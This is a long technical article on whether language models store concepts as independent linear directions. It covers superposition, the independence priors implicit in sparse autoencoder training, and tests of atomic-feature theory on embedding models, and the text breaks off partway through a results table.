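# Whether Concepts in Language Models Are Independent Directions

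## What it means to call concepts independent directions

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It processes the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it holds a vector called the activation, often a list of several thousand numbers, which carries information for later layers to use. Whether a passage is in French or mentions Monday affects what comes next, so the activations must contain information about such properties, which are called concepts. According to the most influential account of how models store concepts, each one has its own direction in the space of activations.

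Most current methods for finding concepts inside models are based on this account, the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers who use those methods usually also assume that the directions are independent of each other. The word "independent" covers several claims, some about geometry and some about the statistics of language, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

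### Concepts as a sum

In symbols, the hypothesis is that an activation x is a weighted sum:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of one concept. Each z is the strength of that concept at a given token position, and it is zero when the concept is absent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis this form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Only the storage step has to be linear. Detecting that a text is in French may take a lot of non-linear computation, but the model then stores the result by adding a multiple of one vector.

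A later layer can measure a concept's strength by taking the dot product of x with the concept's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. If all the directions are perpendicular, the dot product equals the strength exactly. Elhage and colleagues thought networks would represent concepts this way because most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and because a neuron in the next layer can detect the concept in a single step.

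A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that can discuss many subjects presumably needs more concepts than that. But if the directions need only be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the use of such overlapping directions to store more concepts than there are dimensions. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, the readings for others shift a little too.

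Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. Three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so the dot product of any two directions is −0.5. Each concept has strength 1 when it is present.

| Concepts present | Readings along d₁, d₂, d₃ | Same readings, with zero in place of negatives |
|---|---|---|
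| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the overlap produces two spurious negative readings, which a ReLU (the standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes. When two are present, each halves the other's reading, and the ReLU cannot correct this. A decoder that subtracts the lowest reading from all three and then divides by 1.5 does recover the correct values of 1, 1, 0. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as if the text contained none of them, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

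So superposition needs sparsity, meaning that few concepts are present at once. Suppose each of the three concepts is present at 1 percent of token positions, independently of the others. Then, among the positions where at least one is present, only about one in a hundred has two or more. If each is present at 50 percent of positions, the share is four in seven. This arithmetic multiplies the concepts' probabilities, which is valid only if they occur independently. If two rare concepts nearly always appeared together and the model gave them overlapping directions, they would interfere nearly every time they appeared.

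The number of dimensions needed to store sparse concepts depends on how the later layers read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, considered activations in which at most k out of m concepts are present. If any decoding procedure is allowed, a classical result shows that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If every reading must be a single weighted sum that is accurate to within a fixed error, they proved that the requirement rises to nearly k² log m. The total number of concepts can thus still be exponential in the number of dimensions, but having many of them present at the same time requires many more dimensions.

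### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher who accepts the additive formula still has to find the directions, because only x is observable. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions out of a very large set. It has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for each feature, where a feature is one learned direction together with its strength on each input:

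zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then adds up the directions to produce a reconstruction:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder vectors e, the directions d and the constants b and c so as to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest encoder outputs at each token position, setting the rest to zero. K is fixed, so the limit on active features is the same at every position.

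Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token position, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. One feature in the largest SAE responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. About 65 percent of the features in that SAE were never active in a sample of ten million token positions. The researchers choose the number of features, and a feature is not by definition a concept. Whether features match concepts depends on whether concepts have the form built into the SAE's equations.

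### Five claims in one phrase

When people call concepts independent directions, they may mean any of the following:

- One-dimensional: a concept needs one direction, and a single number along it captures what the model stores about that concept.
- Geometric: the directions of different concepts are perpendicular, or nearly so.
- Statistical: concepts occur independently, so that knowing the strength of one at a token position is no help in guessing the strength of another there.
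- Causal: one can change one concept in the model without changing the others.
- Temporal: the code at one token position (the list of all feature strengths there) is independent of the codes at other positions.

The additive formula implies only the one-dimensional claim. It does not specify the angles between the directions or how often the strengths are large at the same time.

One of the five claims can be true of a pair of concepts while another is false. Texts in French mention Paris more often than texts in English do, so the statistical claim is false for "is in French" and "mentions Paris". A model could still give these two concepts exactly perpendicular directions, which would make the geometric claim true. Conversely, French texts may well name Monday about as often as English texts do, which would make the statistical claim true for "is in French" and "names Monday". But a model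 that has to fit many concepts into fewer dimensions could place those two directions at 120 degrees to each other, which would make the geometric claim false.

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that perpendicularity carries no information about statistical dependence, or vice versa. Its counterexample is a vector drawn at random from the surface of a sphere. The vector's coordinates lie along perpendicular axes, but they are not independent, since a value near 1 on one axis forces the values on all the others to be near 0.

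The causal claim can fail even when the geometric claim holds. Suppose the French and Paris directions are perpendicular, and a researcher adds the French direction to the activations while the model is writing about cooking. The model may switch to French and then also start mentioning Paris, because its later layers have learned that French texts often do.

A model can also read concepts independently when their directions are not perpendicular. Garg and colleagues draw the concepts "cat" and "happy" at an angle far from perpendicular and show that a model can still read each one perfectly. If the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8), the model can measure "cat" with the vector (1, −0.75) and "happy" with (0, 1.25). Adding the cat direction to an activation then raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. Clean reading requires the vector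 that measures one concept to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others, but the directions themselves can overlap a good deal. The claim that concept directions are perpendicular is therefore less fundamental than its popularity suggests, and some researchers who rely on it treat it as a convenience. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), for instance, separates the part of a concept that different settings share from the parts specific to each setting, and imposes exact perpendicularity as "a clean idealization" without assuming it of the true directions.

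According to *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. This is a problem only for the claim that each concept is one-dimensional. The plane of the circle could still be perpendicular to the French direction, the day could be statistically unrelated to the language, and a researcher might be able to change either one without changing the other.

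Concepts can be independent of each other at every position in a text without being independent from one position to the next. Even if language and weekday are unrelated, a text that is in French at its fiftieth word is almost certainly in French at its fifty-first. Conversely, if we draw entries at random from a pile of French and English guidebooks and print them as a list, successive entries are independent of each other, but French and Paris still tend to occur together within each entry.

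*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who posits independently manipulable directions is implicitly claiming that the concepts also vary independently in the data. This seems too strong as a matter of logic, since concepts that are correlated in the data can still be changed separately. For example, a translator can put a Paris guidebook into English without changing the city it describes, even though language and city are correlated in books. The claim is much more plausible as a description of the tools, because an SAE's training objective sums a separate term for each token position and contains nothing that links one position to the next.

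### How the hypothesis arose, and whether anyone can test it

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found that in some early models, which assigned each word one fixed vector, the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" was close to the vector for "queen". This suggested that gender was a direction. But the finding is less general than this famous example implies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 percent in a larger one.

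Elhage and colleagues revived the idea in 2022 and combined it with superposition, using tiny networks whose features they had set themselves. They said it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. The first SAEs on language models followed in 2023, when one group applied them to Pythia-70M, a small open model, and a team at Anthropic applied them to a one-layer model. Use of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" then grew quickly. Lee and colleagues found 2 new papers using it in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also sorted papers by how they use the phrase. In the largest group, researchers use it to justify linear tools without testing the hypothesis.

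It is often hard to tell exactly what these papers assume. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its definition had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly. Linear behavior means that the model combines features by addition and expresses their intensity by scaling. Olah considers this much more important than one-dimensionality. He thinks most of the field's methods could adapt with little change if some features turned out to have several dimensions, but researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if features did not add and scale in this way.

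The hypothesis is also ambiguous about how many concepts it covers. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, that models represent some concepts as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all concepts this way. It considers the weak form well supported but the strong form much more speculative, because successful examples, however many, don't show what the rest of the model is doing. In one of its examples, a model represents colored shapes with six directions, three for colors and three for shapes. A large enough SAE could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, and each would look sensible on inspection.

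Lee and colleagues object that nothing can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that a concept with no direction was not one of the "some". They argue that the hypothesis becomes testable only once the model, layer, concept and dataset are specified. Their best illustration is a model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a known property from activations, was only 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but its accuracy at telling "my" pieces from "yours" reached 99 percent at the fourth layer. The model encoded the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it was. Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether a linear reading of the concept exists from whether the model uses it, because a successful probe shows only that the reading exists.

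This seems right, but besides fixing those four things, one also has to specify which claim is being tested. Under the definition that Lee and colleagues propose, a concept is linearly represented if some linear classifier can recover it. Seven weekdays on a circle meet that definition, since a linear classifier can tell seven points on a circle apart. Yet the survey lists circles among the counterexamples to the strong form of the claim.

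The main thesis of *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) is that the hypothesis is a family of claims. A concept may be a displacement added to an activation, a probe used to read the concept from an activation, a term in a sum of many directions, or a subspace of several dimensions. Computers store both displacements and probes as lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers readily swap one for the other. In the cat and happy example, mistaking the cat probe (1, −0.75) for the cat direction and adding it to an activation would raise the cat reading by about 1.56 but also unintentionally lower the happy reading by about 0.94.

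Yao and colleagues also challenge the geometric claim by arguing that angles do not always reflect what a model computes. The attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier token positions, compares vectors called queries and keys. Stretching all the keys along one direction and shrinking the queries to match changes the angles among the keys but leaves the model's output exactly the same. Two directions that are perpendicular there may therefore not be perpendicular in an equivalent version of the model. This objection does not apply to angles measured in the residual stream, the main channel from layer to layer, where Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs, because the rescaling leaves the residual stream unchanged.

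### What depends on the answer

The most immediate question is whether an SAE feature can be read as a concept. If a concept occupies a curve or a group of directions, a feature labeled "Monday" may be a fragment of something larger, and the label will still look right on every example a person checks. Even without this problem, convincing labels are weaker evidence than they appear. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers froze an SAE's directions at their random starting values. A language model then used short verbal descriptions of the features to predict when they would fire, and scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE.

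The stakes are highest in monitoring. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. If the strong form is false, Smith points out, it is not at all clear that listing all of a model's features and checking whether any dangerous one is active is a good strategy, since the list would omit whatever the model stores in another format. Even for concepts that do have a direction, SAE features may not be the best detectors. In a comparison across 500 concepts that Shi and colleagues describe, probes and other methods trained on labeled examples detected the concepts better. The temporal claim also matters for monitoring, because if a concept persists through a passage, a feature that fires at two hundred successive positions is much closer to one piece of evidence than to two hundred.

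Steering, which means changing an activation during a run to alter the output, relies most directly on the causal claim. Templeton and colleagues showed that forcing selected features to high values changes a model's behavior in line with their labels, but they chose those cases and tuned the strengths by hand. Steering with SAE features worked less well on a fixed list of concepts. It scored 0.165 on average on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines fluency, instruction following and presence of the concept, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Some of this deficit came from picking the wrong features, so the result doesn't show that directions in general steer poorly. When later researchers used labeled data to choose which feature to steer with, the results came close to those of a standard fine-tuning method, though still below prompting.

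## Mathematics: the independence that sparse autoencoders assume

Lubana and colleagues argue that researchers who train an SAE assume that concepts occur independently, though they don't usually state this, because minimizing the training loss amounts to a probability calculation that treats the codes at different positions as independent. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this probabilistic method in the 1990s to formalize sparse coding, the technique from vision research on which SAEs are based.

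### From a loss to a probability

The derivation starts with a story about how activations arise. At each token position t, a code zₜ comes from a probability distribution called the prior, which says how likely each code is before anyone looks at the activation. The decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂ₜ. The activation xₜ is that reconstruction plus random noise from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance σ² in every dimension. The probability of an activation, given its code, is then

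P(xₜ | zₜ) ∝ exp(−‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² / 2σ²)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the prior has a similar shape:

P(zₜ) ∝ exp(−ν R(zₜ))

R measures how active the code is, and in the standard SAE it is the sum of the feature strengths. The number ν sets how quickly probability falls as R rises.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the activation is proportional to the product of these two expressions. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the most probable codes for a whole text are the ones that minimize

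Σₜ [ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² / 2σ² + ν R(zₜ) ]

Multiplying the expression by 2σ² does not change where its minimum is, and gives the SAE loss summed over positions, with λ = 2σ²ν. The squared error comes from the likelihood and the penalty comes from the prior. Statisticians call the solution the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The independence appears when one writes out the prior for all T positions together. The penalty is a sum over positions, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

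P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−ν R(z₁)) × … × exp(−ν R(z_T))

Variables whose joint probability factorizes like this are independent by definition. Every factor also has the same form, so the distribution is the same at every position. The SAE objective therefore contains a prior under which codes are independent and identically distributed over time, which is Proposition 4.1 of *Priors in Time*.

The same step applies within a single position. The standard L1 penalty is also a sum over features, so the prior at one position is a product with one factor per feature. Under that prior, learning that the "is in French" feature is active does not change the probability that the "mentions Paris" feature is active.

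Suppose those two concepts have perpendicular directions and both have strength 1 at some position. Two separate features reconstruct the activation with a penalty of 2λ. One feature that points halfway between them reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, so the penalty is √2λ, or about 1.41λ, which is 29 percent lower. An SAE with spare features can therefore lower its loss by learning "French text about Paris" as a separate feature, and the reduction is larger the more often the two concepts occur together.

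Lubana and colleagues also derive the prior for three other common designs. They rewrite the TopK rule as a penalty on any departure from K active features, and this penalty also adds up over positions. The JumpReLU SAE sets every encoder output below a learned threshold to zero, and its loss penalizes the number of active features. The BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest outputs across a whole batch of positions, so K is the average number kept per position.

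| SAE | Prior over features at one position | Number of active features |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Strengths are independent, with one shared distribution | Same distribution at every position |
| JumpReLU | All sets of a given size are equally likely | Same distribution at every position |
| TopK | All sets of K features are equally likely | Exactly K |
| BatchTopK | All sets of a given size are equally likely | Same distribution at every position, with mean K |

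TopK features are not quite independent, because each active feature leaves one fewer place for the others. With K = 20 and 16,384 features, knowing that one feature is active lowers another's chance of being active from 0.122 to 0.116 percent, which hardly matters.

### Runs, shuffles and long texts

This prior fits language badly because topics persist from one position to the next. For example, a feature for the topic of tennis might be active at 10 percent of positions in a large collection of text. If positions are independent, the probability that it is active at 20 given positions in a row is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If an active feature instead stays active with probability 0.95 at each step, that probability is 0.1 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.04. The overall rate is still 10 percent if an inactive feature switches on at about one position in 180.

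The independence prior also assigns the same probability to every arrangement of a given number of active tokens. If the tennis feature is active on 20 of a passage's 200 tokens, the probability is 0.1²⁰ × 0.9¹⁸⁰ whether those tokens form one solid block or are all isolated. Under the persistent process, a block in the middle of the passage is about 10⁶⁷ times as probable as 20 isolated positions.

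*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) proves the general version of this for image models, which hold an activation for each small patch of a picture. Shuffling the patch activations together with their codes does not change the SAE loss. The same proof applies unchanged to positions in a text, although each shuffled activation still contains any information the model gathered from the original context.

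Lubana and colleagues also infer that if codes have the same distribution at every position, the number of active features does too, so its expected value is the same at the fifth word as at the five-hundredth. This is an odd assumption for a contract or a novel, because by the five-hundredth word the reader knows the parties, the setting and much else that bears on what comes next, and at the fifth word knows very little. They did find that the dimensionality of activations rises through a text.

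The corollary constrains some SAEs much more than others. A TopK SAE uses K features at every position. In the other three designs, the prior gives the count the same distribution at every position, but the actual count can vary, and its average can be higher late in a text.

### A circle on a budget of one

Proposition 4.2 of the same paper concerns concepts that form curves or surfaces. A fixed set of K features can only produce reconstructions in a flat region of K dimensions, so no single set can accurately reconstruct all of a smooth surface with more than K dimensions. An SAE with low error must therefore change which features are active somewhere on the surface, and nearby points on either side of the change get different codes. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching.

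The effect is easiest to see on a circle of radius 1. An SAE with 36 directions in the plane of the circle, 10 degrees apart, can approximate every point on the circle with one active feature. For a point at an angle θ from the nearest direction, the best strength is cos θ and the remaining error is sin θ. Since θ is at most 5 degrees, the error is at most 0.087. The squared error averages only about 0.25 percent of the variance over the circle, so the SAE is excellent by the usual measure.

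Its codes, however, do not reliably reflect how close points are. Points at 4 and 6 degrees lie 0.035 apart, but their codes share no active features, because the first point activates only the feature at 0 degrees and the second only the feature at 10 degrees. The points at 4 and −4 degrees are four times as far apart, yet they get identical codes, in which only the feature at 0 degrees is active, with a strength of 0.998. Someone who compared codes to find out which days or months the model treats as similar would get the wrong answer in both cases.

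Allowing two features to be active at once removes the problem. With four directions at right angles, the codes for 4 and 6 degrees are (0.998, 0.070) and (0.995, 0.105) on the same pair of features, and reconstruction is exact. The limit on active features therefore causes the circle to break up here. Actual SAEs allow tens or hundreds of active features, but these have to represent everything the activation contains at that position, not only the circle.

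Lubana and colleagues state the proposition for budgets less than or equal to the dimension of the surface, but their proof covers only smaller budgets. When the two are equal, the proposition is not true in general. For example, a straight ray from the origin is one-dimensional, and a single feature can reconstruct every point on it without any switching. A circle is also one-dimensional, but it forces a switch at a budget of one because it bends. Lubana and colleagues left the proposition out of the version they published at the ICLR conference in 2026, though they kept the informal argument that SAEs can fail when activations need more features than the budget allows.

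### What the derivation proves

The algebra behind Proposition 4.1 is sound, but the result is about the objective. A trained SAE can still produce dependent codes, because the codes also depend on the data. For one feature with reading x along its direction, minimizing (x − z)² + λz gives the code z = x − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 1 and the reading is 5 at each of 20 successive positions, the code is 4.5 at all 20. Such a run has negligible probability under the prior, but the SAE still produces it, with slightly reduced strength.

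Minimizing an SAE loss summed over positions can also be understood as a way to find directions that work well for a typical activation. On this view, "assumes independence" is too strong, and it would be fairer to say that the method makes no use of dependence between positions. Similarly, averaging daily rainfall readings ignores the order of the days, but given enough days it estimates the average accurately even if successive days are related.

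Another reason not to read the L1 prior as a belief about language is that it implies every concept is present in every text, which nobody who trains a ReLU SAE thinks. The prior gives zero probability to a strength of exactly zero, so a code drawn from it would have every feature active. Zeros appear only in the most probable code given the activation.

Still, ignoring dependence has a drawback, which is greatest where the evidence at a position is weak. Suppose that in the middle of the tennis passage one reading falls to 0.4, perhaps through interference from other concepts. With λ = 1, the code there is zero, which leaves a gap in the run. If we add to the loss half the squared difference from each neighbor's strength, and hold both neighbors at 4.5, the best code at the weak position becomes 2.2, which fills the gap. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the topic was still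 present at that word, and we can't determine that from the algebra.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found signs of both effects in SAEs trained without a temporal prior on two small open models. After a feature fired, later activations stayed aligned with its direction, and for longer in real documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents. This supports the view that the learned directions pick up lasting information regardless of the prior. But adding a fitted multiple of earlier feature strengths to the reconstruction also reduced its error at later positions, and most of the multiples were positive, so the later codes were missing some of the signal that had persisted. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) likewise reports that features for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions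 in a passage.

The most direct test is to change only the prior. Mencattini and colleagues did this for images by replacing the independence prior with one that splits each code into a smooth part, which tends to agree with neighboring patches, and a local part, which tends to differ from them. On synthetic data with known directions, the new prior improved concept recovery in 288 of 300 settings. They had built this spatial coherence into the data, so the result shows that a matching prior helps, but not that real activations match it. On activations from a real image model, the features also lined up better with concepts and regions, but reconstruction of fine detail got worse.

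Every method has some kind of prior. Lubana and colleagues' alternative moves the independence assumption to the part of each activation that earlier text does not predict, and they acknowledge that this is "still an assumption".

### Each encoder favors a geometry

The derivation of Proposition 4.1 deliberately leaves out the encoder. In practice, an SAE's encoder computes a code in one pass instead of searching for the most probable one, and the result is often somewhat worse. The encoder's design also restricts which codes are possible, and more data cannot outweigh that restriction.

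Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, work out the restrictions. They treat the last step of the encoder as a projection, which replaces a list of raw scores with the nearest list that obeys certain rules. For ReLU, no entry may be negative. For TopK, no entry may be negative and at most K may be nonzero. They then ask where in activation space a given feature is active.

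A ReLU feature is active wherever eᵢ · x + bᵢ is positive, which is one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU feature is also active on one side of a flat boundary. Either kind can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK feature is active when its score is among the K highest, so where it is active depends on the scores of other features. If the encoder has no constants, doubling the length of an activation doubles every score and doesn't change their ranking, so which TopK features are active depends on the activation's direction but not its length. Because K is fixed, TopK suits concepts that all need the same number of features.

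To test the part about boundaries, Hindupur and colleagues placed six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart, at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from the center. The three far clusters form a triangle with the near ones inside it, so no straight line can separate a near cluster from all the far ones. They scored each SAE's best features by F1, which reaches 1 only when a feature fires on every point in a cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near one. TopK was mediocre on both. Their new design, SpaDE, whose features respond to distance from learned points, scored 1 on both.

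Another of their experiments concerns the corollary about constant sparsity. They made five clusters with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK used the same number of features on each and explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded that cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more features on the clusters that needed them, even though their priors assign the same distribution to the number of active features everywhere. So data can override the assumption of constant sparsity in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but not in TopK, where K is fixed. If activations do get richer as a text goes on, this should harm TopK most.

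Hindupur and colleagues conclude that an SAE determines which concepts a researcher can see. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the clearest failures occur in data built to violate each SAE design's assumptions. They also found a similar pattern in a two-layer language model trained on an artificial grammar, where different parts of speech needed different values of K and SpaDE again had the cleanest features. But SpaDE has its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into overly narrow features.

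These experiments also treat each concept as a cluster, and each point belongs to only one. Under the additive formula, however, one activation contains many concepts, so "is in French" and "mentions Paris" can both be terms in the same sum. Hindupur and colleagues say that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts and that the pattern of co-occurring features may differ when concepts overlap. Their results are therefore most relevant to concepts like weekdays or parts of speech, where one value rules out the rest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) extends their analysis to curves, which an SAE can capture with either a group of directions that span the curve or a series of landmarks along it.

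## Mathematics and its test: what should be seen if concepts are single directions

An SAE returns a list of directions whether or not the model stores concepts as single directions, so the list is poor evidence that it does. A better test would be a prediction that follows from single directions and could easily turn out false. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) derives three such predictions and tests them on two large models. The paper makes the strongest current case for single directions, and it assumes much less independence than the prior behind SAE training.

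### Room for enough directions

Concepts can be single directions only if activations have room for all the concepts a model needs. Garg and colleagues proved a bound of nearly k² log m dimensions for reading concepts with weighted sums when k of m concepts are present at once, which leaves plenty of room if k is small. Their construction uses random directions in enough dimensions that no two overlap by more than ε/k, where ε is the largest tolerable error. If no concept's strength exceeds 1, the k concepts present can shift a reading by at most ε. About 3,500 dimensions are enough to keep errors below 0.5 for a million concepts with four present at once. Increasing the total to a trillion concepts would only double the dimensions needed, but having eight present at once instead of four would quadruple them.

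No choice of directions avoids this nearly quadratic growth. With too few dimensions, every large group of concepts contains a pair that interfere, so some concept receives interference from at least 2k others. At least k of those push its reading the same way, so a text that contains all k of them gives a wrong reading. Adding a constant and a ReLU to the reading, as an SAE's encoder does, barely helps.

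These are worst cases, and typical ones are milder. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions overlap by about 1/64. A hundred such overlaps with random signs add up to about 0.16, which a model could tolerate. But if they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.6, which is more than the full strength of a concept. So how many concepts a model can represent in practice depends on whether concepts that occur together have overlaps of the same sign.

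### Why the directions would be unique

Even if a model has room to give each concept its own direction, other descriptions may still be possible. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that, without strong assumptions, many sets of directions can reproduce the same activations.

Peng and colleagues use a single postulate, which says that there is a dictionary of M directions and that every activation is exactly the sum of at most K of them, with non-negative strengths. The directions may overlap, but any combination of up to 2K of them, with coefficients v, must have length at least γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0. This guarantees that two different codes, meaning sets of at most K directions with their strengths, never produce the same activation.

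The overlap condition rules out opposite directions, because equal amounts of each cancel. A model that stored "hot" and "cold" as opposite directions would therefore violate the postulate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes heavy overlap as likely unavoidable in large language models, partly because their features are correlated.

If the postulate holds, and the codes are varied enough to satisfy a condition known as richness, the dictionary is unique in a fairly strong sense. No dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly can make do with a sparsity budget below K. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K features on some input. And an exact dictionary with M directions and a budget of K is the original one, perhaps in a different order. Peng and colleagues therefore call the M directions atoms. (Larger dictionaries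 with a budget of K or more remain possible.)

They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree" to save a word. To describe a tree on its own, this person has to add a second invented word, "nosidewalk", using two words where "tree" would have been enough. The invented vocabulary is efficient only as long as trees and sidewalks always appear together.

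The proof links each atom to the features that rebuild it in the rival dictionary. If no input needs 2K features, each atom can be matched to a different feature among those linked to it, so the rival dictionary has at least M features. Peng and colleagues checked the theory's results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. They also proved that, for almost every choice of directions, a smaller dictionary needs far more than twice as many features on some input. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 10 percent smaller than the atomic one would need more than 300 features on some input.

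Most of the theorem's power comes from the richness condition. It requires that every set of K atoms has inputs built from just those atoms, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. Without it, a dictionary could assign one direction to each text and use one feature at a time. Strictly speaking, no finite collection of texts is rich, because a separate line through each activation would cover them all. If a model has a million atoms and uses 100 at a time, the condition also requires inputs for about 10⁴⁴² sets, and some of those sets are impossible, such as one that includes "dog" but not "animal".

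Still, richness is a much weaker condition than statistical independence. French and Paris could occur together in 99 percent of the texts that contain either, and the theorem would still apply as long as the other texts were varied enough.

### What a dictionary that is too small should find

Nobody knows M, and it is probably far larger than any SAE. The theorem that makes the theory testable, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, therefore concerns dictionaries with only m directions, where m is less than M. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. Suppose the dictionary has the right budget K and its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Then it contains a close approximation of every atom for which

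pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C depends on neither m nor M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms qualify, starting with the most common. Merged features such as "sidewalktree" should give way to atoms and not come back.

The theorem makes three assumptions about the data. Every input contains exactly K atoms, which is an odd assumption for texts of different lengths. The atoms' strengths vary over their whole range without moving in lockstep. And whenever one atom is present, any other is absent with probability at least ρ. This allows concepts to be correlated, but in the proof C grows in proportion to 1/ρ once ρ is small. If a concept appears without another in only 1 percent of its occurrences, it has to be roughly a hundred times more common for the guarantee to cover it than if ρ were near 1.

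The guarantee also covers few atoms. If the prevalence of atoms falls with the square of their rank and C is as low as 1, it covers about 64 atoms in an SAE with 4,096 features and about 360 in one with 131,072. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their simulated SAEs recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

Hierarchies break the regularity condition, since "dog" never occurs without "pet". A further theorem covers families of one parent and two children, exactly one of which accompanies the parent each time. A large enough dictionary then has a feature that is active whenever the parent is present, and another for each child. But the theorem doesn't fix the child's direction. For any λ of zero or more,

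z_pet a_pet + z_dog a_dog = (z_pet + λz_dog) a_pet + z_dog (a_dog − λa_pet)

Both sides give the same activation, with the two features active on the same texts. So even in the theory most favorable to single directions, "dog" has no definite direction, although the set of texts where it is active is definite.

Peng and colleagues use the same family to explain feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones.

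| Features available for the family | What the SAE learns | Is one feature active for every pet? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Mostly pet, with some cat and dog mixed in | Yes |
| Two | Pet plus cat; pet plus dog | No |
| Three | Pet; cat; dog | Yes |

They call the mixtures "molecules". On this account, the general feature should disappear in medium-sized SAEs and return in large ones. We wouldn't expect it to return if larger SAEs simply split concepts more finely, so this is the boldest of the three predictions.

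### Three tests

The tests used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on the vectors of about 90 million texts. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE have a match in every larger one. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had such a match. The share was lower for other sizes. A comparison with SAEs trained from a different random seed (the number that sets the initial weights) helps to interpret these results.

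| SAE size | Gemini features with a match in every larger SAE | Nemotron features with a match in every larger SAE | Gemini features with a match in an SAE of the same size but another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

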